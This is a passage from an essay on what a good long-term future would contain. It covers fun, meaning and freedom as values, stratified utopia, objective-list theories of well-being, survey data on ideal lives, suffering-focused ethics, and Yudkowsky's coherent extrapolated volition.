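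One proposed formula counts every good experience but gives repeats less weight. It also rewards peak experiences, protects the worst off, and penalizes lives of steady decline and the use of energy. It is tested against an imagined opponent who can change only the rule for deciding when two experiences are the same. If the rule treats most experiences as alike, the highest-scoring future is a nearly empty universe with a few masterpieces in it. If it treats almost all of them as different, the highest-scoring future contains endless near-copies of barely happy people. A badly made rule could even count three experiences repeated in a loop as new each time.

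The writer would stop the loop by comparing each experience with everything that has already happened. Another fix is to give credit for the development of a lasting mind, so that the ten-thousandth child who learns to read counts in full. This would also explain what is wrong with Mara climbing the same cliff for a million years and forgetting it every night, since her mind would never develop. But the writer concedes that someone could create minds just to give them false development, and that people would still have to decide what they care about, whatever formula they used.

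MacAskill defends a related theory in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft based on work with Christian Tarsney. On this theory, each near-duplicate of an existing life or experience adds less value than the one before, and their total value has a limit. MacAskill argues that barely good lives can cover only a small part of the range of possible experience, so no number of them could be better than a varied population of excellent lives. One of Forethought's readers objected that a life can be barely good on balance and still have many ups and downs, so a population of such lives could be as varied as one likes. *The Reified Referent* suggests that variety may be useful without being good in itself, and raises the worry that people who prize it could end up welcoming a wider range of suffering.

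All these methods suit fun better than the other two values. A commenter on *A Formula for Fun* objected that many conceptions of a good future, including liberal ones and those concerned with the story of a life, don't fit a field of experience. Consequences link moments, so we can't find them by looking at each moment separately. Freedom depends partly on what a ruler would have done, so two futures with the same experiences can differ in how free people are.

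### Giving different values different places

People who can't agree on a formula could divide the universe instead. *Stratified Utopia* distinguishes "mundane" values, such as raising children and going to parties, from "exotic" ones, such as creating as much well-being as possible. Mundane values need few resources, preferably near home, while exotic values can use any amount of matter, wherever it is. If the region around Earth is devoted to mundane values and the distant galaxies to exotic ones, each set of values might be 99% satisfied.

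In the author's bargaining example, one side values the near resources at 100 and the distant ones at 1, and the other side's values are reversed. If they split both equally, each side gets 50.5. If each takes what it values more, each gets 100 out of a possible 101.

The result would be a series of layers around Earth. The innermost looks like the present world without its atrocities. Further out are layers where people live for centuries, then layers with material abundance, then layers where people redesign their bodies. Beyond those are simulated worlds and minds that are no longer human. The outermost layers might contain only bliss, or matter arranged for purposes that nobody today could understand.

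This division would largely remove the conflict between common-sense utopia and the wish to use every galaxy. It would also let people who want simulated lives have them without turning everyone's home into a computer, and it would make room for something like a right to normalcy. It doesn't help when people want the same place. The author's example is Jerusalem's Temple Mount, where some people would mourn if nobody rebuilt the ancient temple and others would mourn the loss of the mosque. It also doesn't help when one group can't bear what another does, however far away. A reader gave the example of people who regard wild nature as full of suffering and people who regard life under AI management as torture.

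The conflicts within Mara's own life would remain too, whichever layer she lives in. She would still need friends who will stay for her staircase, and little would be at stake in a quarrel she can erase. The division could even separate her from friends. Leo wants to die at eighty and Mara wants to live for thousands of years, so they might belong in different layers, though the author thinks ordinary people may not mind having immortal neighbours.

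The author puts the chance of such a future at about 5%, which comes from multiplying rough estimates for four conditions:

- resources go to whoever values them most (75%);
- mundane and exotic values have comparable influence when people divide the resources (50%);
- the two kinds of value still want different resources by then (45%);
- the division lasts (30%).

The author gave a range of 5% to 10% in reply to a reader and said it could easily change. The reader had complained that the essay starts from an attractive future and looks for reasons to expect it, and thought a war over values would probably end with one winner taking everything.

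The design itself also creates a conflict between meaning and freedom. The author wants firewalls that stop people in the inner layers from learning about the outer ones, because ordinary concerns might seem trivial beside what was happening there. But people can't choose to leave for a place they have never heard of. The author accepts that this seems unjust, since most measures of welfare would rank the inner lives lower, and suggests moving people outward when they die if they would approve on reflection. Someone who would have wanted to leave at thirty might therefore have to wait fifty years.

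## Objections to lists of values

Anyone who proposes a compromise between fun, consequences and freedom assumes that these are the right values to balance. Some philosophers doubt that they are, and others think nobody should draw up such a list at all.

### Why these goods and not others

Suppose one of Mara's neighbours asks why a good future needs fun but doesn't need religion or tidiness. A hedonist can answer that anything good is good for the pleasure in it. Someone who defends a list seems able to say only that fun belongs on it and tidiness doesn't. This arbitrariness objection looks more serious when one compares lists. Finnis includes both play and religion. *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being* (Fletcher 2013) lists achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue, but not play or freedom. *The Desirability of the Good* (Reichlin 2025)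 gives autonomy as a typical item but play as a disputed one.

Fletcher replies that "all explanation stops somewhere". A hedonist can explain why a warm bath is good for Leo, but not why pleasure is good for him. Fletcher compares the Ten Commandments, which list wrong actions, with the theory that actions are wrong because God forbids them. He concludes that hedonism is a list with one item, and so resembles the commandments, because it names what is good for people without explaining why it is good.

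So hedonists can't object to unexplained goods as such. They can still object that a list of three goods contains three unexplained facts, while their theory contains only one. Rice (2013), in *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being*, argues that there is no conceptual reason to prefer a theory with a single good. Simplicity is a reason to choose between theories only when they fit the cases equally well, and the two sides disagree about whether hedonism fits them. A list can also be partly right long before anyone can explain it. Antoine Lavoisier's 1789 list of chemical elements wrongly included light and heat, but it also included real elements, more than a century before physicists could explain why those substances were elements.

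A list without an explanation therefore needs some way to catch its mistakes. Reichlin suggests that the goods on it share the property of being desirable, and that something is desirable if it meets five conditions:

- most people want it most of the time;
- most people who get it welcome it, even if they didn't want it before;
- the satisfaction lasts;
- people who have it without noticing can come to appreciate it;
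- people miss it badly when they lose it.

Revenge fails because the satisfaction soon fades. Freedom does well, especially on the last condition, since people who have always been free rarely think about their freedom until a government takes it away. Reichlin doubts that pleasure itself belongs on the list, because it generally gives no lasting satisfaction. Fun is also less certain than freedom, since an afternoon's fun may fade as quickly as the satisfaction of revenge. Being useful to others has a mixed record too, because many retirees seem to manage without their jobs.

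The residents of a plastic utopia could edit themselves so that they never missed their freedom, and freedom would then fail the fifth condition. Reichlin can answer that people's reactions are only evidence of what is good for them, which is really based on human nature. But the same technology could change human nature too. His conditions are useful for choosing a list for people as they are now, and people considering such an edit would do well to apply them beforehand.

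### Goods that leave a person cold

The philosopher Peter Railton wrote in 1986 that what is good for a person must have some connection with what he would find attractive, at least if he were rational and aware. He called the alternative "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Fanciullo's *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare* gives the example of Ann, whose job is tedious, whose family is manipulative and whose religion only shames her. It would be absurd to insist that all three are good for her because work, family and religion are good for most people.

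How much this objection threatens a list depends on how a good must be connected to the person it benefits. Dale Dorsey discusses a strict version, on which nothing is good for a person unless she values it. Fanciullo thinks this is too strict. Babies and dogs don't value anything in the required sense, but health is surely good for them. A man might also share years of affection and laughter with his friends and, oddly, not value friendship. It doesn't seem intolerable to tell him that his friendships were good for him anyway.

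Fanciullo therefore proposes the weaker condition that having the good must involve some positive feeling connected with it. Being disposed to pursue something isn't enough. He borrows Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he sees but gets nothing out of it and doesn't care about the music. Ann is much like this man when she goes to her meetings.

Fun automatically meets Fanciullo's condition because enjoyment is part of its definition, but freedom may not. Reichlin thinks freedom improves the lives of people who never notice it, whereas Fanciullo's condition implies that it does not benefit someone who lives and dies in a free country without ever having a feeling about it. A defender of freedom could say that it matters to that person as a right, or because it made his marriage and career his own choices. The condition also implies that Metz's Mother Teresa, who feels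 alienated from her work, does not benefit from it, whatever its consequences. Her life could still be meaningful, since Railton's claim is only about what is good for a person.

One reply is to include the feeling in the theory. Parfit suggested in *Reasons and Persons* that pleasure and worthwhile activity may each have little value alone, and that what is good for someone is to have both together. Philosophers call this a hybrid theory, and Wolf's account of meaning has the same form. A hybrid theory deals well with Ann's case, but a strict version implies that a pleasure with no worthwhile object has no value, which is hard to believe of a hospital patient who enjoys a silly film. A milder version counts every pleasure as good, and as better when its object is worthwhile.

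Fletcher points out that hedonism can be alienating too. An ascetic may avoid pleasure for fear of corrupting his soul, yet a hedonist has to say that any pleasure the ascetic feels is good for him. Fletcher also distinguishes what is good for people from what others may do about it. Even if climbing would be good for Leo, nobody is entitled to force him to climb.

However, a machine could satisfy every hybrid theory by editing Leo until he loved climbing. That would miss the point of the objection, which is that a theory of Leo's good should fit him as he is. Railton allows for people who are confused or ignorant, but Leo is neither, which makes it more doubtful that his warm baths leave him missing anything.

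### Whose ideals are these?

Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Banks all write in English for readers who like science fiction, and so do many of their critics. Perhaps the wish for endless novelty and very long lives is only a taste that these writers and their readers share.

Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018), in *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, provide some of the best evidence on this. They asked 2,392 people in nine places, and later 5,650 people in 27 countries, how much of various good things they would choose if they could have any amount. Participants chose their ideal levels of health, freedom, happiness, pleasure and self-esteem on scales from 0 to 100, where 100 meant "only happiness, no sadness ever" for happiness and "absolute freedom" for freedom. They also wrote down the IQ they would like and how long they would like to live, first if they aged normally and then if a pill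 kept them young.

Most people chose less than the maximum, with answers clustering between 70 and 80. In the first study, more than a third chose perfect health, but fewer than one in ten chose happiness without any sadness. Even with the pill, only 29% wanted to live forever, and the median answer was 120 years.

The researchers had predicted more modest ideals in what they call holistic cultures, where Buddhism, Confucianism, Hinduism, Jainism or Taoism has been the main influence. Many people in these traditions expect good and bad to alternate and depend on each other. The first study included China, Hong Kong, India and Japan in this group, and the second added South Korea and Singapore.

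| Ideal for oneself | Holistic, first study | Other, first study | Holistic, second study | Other, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five scales | 74.4 | 80.0 | 71.8 | 78.2 |
| IQ | 118 | 127 | 125 | 128 |
| Median lifespan, normal ageing | 85 | 90 | 85 | 90 |
| Median lifespan, eternal youth | 100 | 150 | 100 | 150 |

People in some cultures tend to avoid the ends of any scale. This could explain the first row, but the same difference appeared on the lifespan question, which had no scale. The Philippines and Indonesia, which are Asian but not holistic by the researchers' definition, had two of the four highest averages in the second study. Hornsey and colleagues admit they never measured holistic thinking directly, so something else about these countries might explain the results.

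The answers on the five scales do little to support the charge of parochialism. The two groups differ by about six points out of a hundred, and after allowing for age, income and similar differences, this gap accounts for only 3% to 4% of the variation between people. National averages ranged from 64 in South Korea to 84 in Mexico, so people nearly everywhere want a good deal of freedom and happiness. But most of the people surveyed would not want to live to the age at which Elina Makropulos gave up, while Williams and Yudkowsky argued about whether life could be worth living for ever. The survey didn't cover fun or making a difference, and it reached only people who fill in online questionnaires.

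The answers are also awkward for anyone who thinks that more of a good thing is always better, though people may refuse the maximum of one good to leave room for another. A life without any sadness would rule out grieving for a friend, and "absolute freedom" may suggest a place without laws. Someone with these reasons could still agree that more happiness is better, other things equal. The answers about lifespan are harder to explain, since someone still young and healthy at 120 would have no obvious reason to want to die. Perhaps people think of 120 because it is close to the longest human life so far, in which case their answers reflect the limits of their imagination rather than how long they would want to live.

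### Why imagined utopias repel people

Failures of imagination can also mislead people who write lists. In 1943 George Orwell, writing as John Freeman, published an essay called "Can Socialists Be Happy?" in the left-wing weekly *Tribune*. He argued that the best-known attempts to describe permanent happiness had all failed. H. G. Wells imagined worlds without war, dirt and disease, which everyone wants to abolish, but hardly anyone wants to live in those worlds. Jonathan Swift wrote brilliantly about human folly, but the wise horses he admired lead dreary lives and seem to welcome death. Descriptions of the Christian heaven fail too, and Orwell noted that preachers who can describe hell in detail fall back on words like "bliss" when they get to heaven.

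Orwell compared utopian writers to a man with toothache who thinks happiness consists in not having toothache. These writers take something that was valuable because it brought relief and imagine it continuing forever. When most people were overworked, for example, heaven was a place of endless rest.

A serious objection to a list of fun, meaning and freedom is that these are what people miss when they have boring jobs and bossy managers. Someone who had always had all three might notice that something else was missing, which nobody today could name. The objection doesn't show that the three aren't good, just as the fact that people with toothache long to be rid of it doesn't show that being rid of it isn't good. But it is a reason to expect the list to be incomplete.

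Holden Karnofsky, a writer and co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tested the appeal of utopias more directly. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, he reports showing several hundred people descriptions of ideal societies, some from books and some his own. None received an average rating as high as 4 on a five-point scale. The most popular one described a society where people had enough money to do whatever they liked, as long as they didn't interfere with anyone else. A description that emphasised government did very badly, although most respondents were on the political left.

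Karnofsky thinks that detailed utopias put people off because they sound dull, homogeneous and alien. They sound dull because they lack conflict, which is part of humour and friendship as well as plots. They sound homogeneous because a writer can describe only a few ways of life, and each suits only some readers. They sound alien because any world very different from the reader's own seems to be missing something. His example is *Walden Two* (1948), a novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner, in which people work four hours a day at jobs they choose and spend the rest of their time on art, chess and tennis. Each detail sounds like an improvement, but together they made Karnofsky picture fake smiles and a vague pressure not to complain.

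A writer can avoid these problems by describing only a framework, as Nozick did, and leaving readers to fill in their own lives. But a framework is hard to picture, so few people find it moving. *Actually possible* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains a similar contrast between concrete utopias, which tend to be slightly altered versions of the present world, and sublime ones, which are beyond understanding and can lose their emotional appeal. Carlsmith suggests starting from the best moments of one's own life and imagining how much further they might go in the same direction.

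Karnofsky's complaints that imagined utopias sound dull and homogeneous closely match two items on the list, fun and options. The list may identify what is wrong with these utopias, but if Karnofsky is right, almost any short description of a society would sound dull and homogeneous, including one of a real city full of interesting people. He points out that the present world would probably have sounded horrible to most people a thousand years ago. So a reader who feels that Mara's town lacks something needs to check whether Mara would lack it or the author just didn't mention it.

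### Justice, animals and digital minds

Orwell thought that socialists' real aim was human brotherhood, a world in which people love one another instead of cheating and killing one another. He thought happiness might follow, but only as a by-product. The list of fun, meaning and optionality omits love and several other things that many people would put first.

Suppose Mara's town reserves its council seats for descendants of the people who owned the first machines. Everyone else has fun, writes songs that others love, and can leave whenever they like. This seems unjust, even if the council governs well and nobody minds. A defender of the list can fairly reply that it is meant to describe what makes a life good, not how much each person should get. But then anyone who wants to judge a whole society also needs a theory of justice.

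Animals raise the question of whose lives count, as well as which goods count. *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), another essay by MacAskill and Moorhouse, estimates that people slaughter about 200 million chickens a day. Many groups of people won better treatment by protesting and organising, which chickens can't do. Digital minds (conscious beings that run on computers), if they ever exist, may not be able to either. A company could design them never to complain and even to enjoy their servitude. They would score well on fun, and nobody would be threatening them, but many people would still think something had gone badly wrong.

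Defenders of the list can adapt it to include other species. Young pigs and ravens play, and a hen is better off if she can get out of a cage. Nussbaum extended her own list of capabilities to animals in *Justice for Animals* (2023). But it would make little sense to say that a hen's life is worse because she never made an important difference to the world. She mostly needs to avoid suffering, and the list leaves out suffering. Fletcher acknowledges that his own list is only half a theory, because it covers what is good for people but not what is bad for them.

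### Suffering that fun cannot offset

Suffering-focused views hold that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness, and the stricter ones hold that no amount of fun can make up for severe suffering. Suppose a billion happy people could each gain 1 point of well-being if a thousand others each lost 100,000 points through torture. The gains add up to a billion points and the losses to a hundred million, so simple addition favours the torture. In "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" (1973), Ursula K. Le Guin imagined a joyful city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child in a cellar, and many readers side with the people who leave.

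A concern for justice could explain this reaction too, since the child suffers for other people's benefit. But suffering-focused views also rest on a difference between pain and the absence of pleasure. If a distant planet stays empty, nobody is there to miss the fun. Someone in agony has an urgent problem that other people's fun does not solve.

Choices within a single life seem to count against the strict view. Many people would accept an hour of terrible pain for fifty more years of happiness, and would be glad afterwards that they had. Defenders of the view can answer that people make this judgement before or after the pain, when they are comfortable, and that during the worst minute they might give anything to make it stop. It isn't obvious which judgement to trust, because the person in agony knows best what the pain is like but is in no state to consider the fifty years.

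In a well-known 1958 objection, R. N. Smart argued that if preventing suffering had absolute priority, a ruler who could kill everyone instantly and painlessly would have a duty to do it. Defenders reply that a world where every life was free of suffering would be just as good as an empty one, and that far more people could agree to aim for it. They add that violence would in practice probably lead to more suffering, and that classical utilitarians would also have to favour ending a world in which pain outweighed pleasure. These are good reasons not to fear that people who hold this view will turn to violence. But the strictest version of the view still implies that an empty universe is better than a paradise in which one person once has a headache.

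One could avoid this by saying that only suffering above some threshold can't be offset. Enough fun could then make up for a million migraines just below the threshold, but not for a single migraine just above it. Any fixed minimum produces the same kind of strange jump. Even so, someone who doubts that fun could ever justify torture doesn't need an exact threshold to put preventing torture first.

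David Pearce's programme would make much of this dispute unnecessary. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), he proposed using genetic engineering and other technologies to abolish suffering in all sentient life, including wild animals. People differ in how happy they usually are, partly because of their genes, and he wants to raise everyone's range of moods until even their worst days are pleasant. He wants moods to keep rising and falling, rather than everyone feeling the same constant bliss. A drop from great to mild happiness would signal that something was wrong, as pain does now.

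In 2019 doctors reported that Jo Cameron, a woman from Scotland, had a rare mutation and felt almost no pain or anxiety. She had needed hardly any painkillers after a normally painful operation, but she often burned herself and noticed only when she smelled burning. Machines in Mara's town could watch for burns, so this practical objection would be weak there.

Grief is a harder case. In Pearce's world, Mara would be less happy than usual if Leo died, but never miserable. Many people would find that a little cold, and most people Hornsey and colleagues surveyed wanted some sadness in their lives. But they were probably thinking of grief and disappointment, not torture. A future with some grief could still abolish the agony that suffering-focused writers care about most, and it would offer plenty of fun.

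### A process instead of a list

If any list of values is likely to be incomplete, it may seem wiser to build a process that finds out what people should want instead. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed such a process, which he called coherent extrapolated volition, as a goal for a very powerful AI system. He gave the example of a man who wants a diamond and picks box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. The man wants box A in one sense, but he also wants box B in the sense that he would choose it if he knew more. Yudkowsky called this second kind of wish the man's volition.

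The AI system would extrapolate people's volition by working out what they would want if they were better informed, could think more quickly, had come closer to their own ideals of themselves, and had spent longer maturing in one another's company. It would act only on the wishes that these improved versions of people agreed on. Yudkowsky wanted the system to need less agreement to stop something than to make it happen. The result would not have to be permanent, since people might turn out to want a different process.

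Railton had already used a similar idea to define what is good for one person. On his account, as Zhuang explains in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, something is good for Mara if a fully rational and fully informed version of her would want the actual Mara to desire it. Such views are attractive mainly because they leave room to correct the values of the people who set the process up.

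But somebody has to choose the process, and that choice depends on values. The designers must decide whether to extrapolate the wishes of children, the dead, chimpanzees and digital minds. They must also decide what counts as improving someone. A devout man may wish he had fewer doubts, but knowing more might give him more of them. The order in which people learn things may matter too. Someone who began with ten thousand hours of music might reach different conclusions from someone who began by spending ten thousand hours learning about starving animals, even if both eventually learned the same facts.

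The designers would also need a way to tell whether the process had gone wrong. Yudkowsky considered having a last judge, who would look at the future the system was about to create and could veto it. Suppose that future consisted of one blissful moment repeated until the end of time. If the judge vetoed it, she would be relying on her own belief that variety matters. Without any beliefs of that kind, she would have to approve whatever she saw.

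Defenders of a process can reply that choosing one takes fewer values than designing a whole future. People who disagree about whether a defendant is guilty can still agree on fair rules for the trial. This good reply also supports MacAskill's idea of viatopia. It suggests using the list as evidence, so that if a process led to a world without fun or freedom, people would need a very good explanation before accepting the result.

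The extrapolated wishes might not agree. Forethought warns that present agreement may be misleading, because goods such as health, wealth and autonomy are useful for almost any purpose. Hedonists and desire theorists both want people to be healthy, although neither thinks health is good in itself. Once everyone is healthy and technology can achieve very specific goals, hedonists may want undifferentiated bliss, while desire theorists may want lives full of satisfied wishes.

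People may also agree now because they have done so little thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare them to walkers who set out from the same spot in different directions and are still close together after ten metres, but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. Some agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after the United States government had tried hard to end the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

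Superintelligent advisers could correct mistakes about facts and logic, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that to remove some disagreements. But people could start from different values, choose different advisers, and never come to agree. Some might not care what they would think after a million years of reflection. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore put more hope in partial agreement combined with trade than in everyone reaching the same view. MacAskill once guessed that the future, if humanity survives, would on average achieve less than 1% of its possible value, and these arguments raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%.

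Freedom is especially vulnerable to this problem. A hedonist in Mara's town may defend the right to leave as long as rulers make mistakes that cause misery. But if a machine could one day guarantee her neighbours more bliss by keeping them in, her hedonism would give her no reason to let them leave. Anyone who wants the right to last needs to know which of its current supporters would still defend it in that case.
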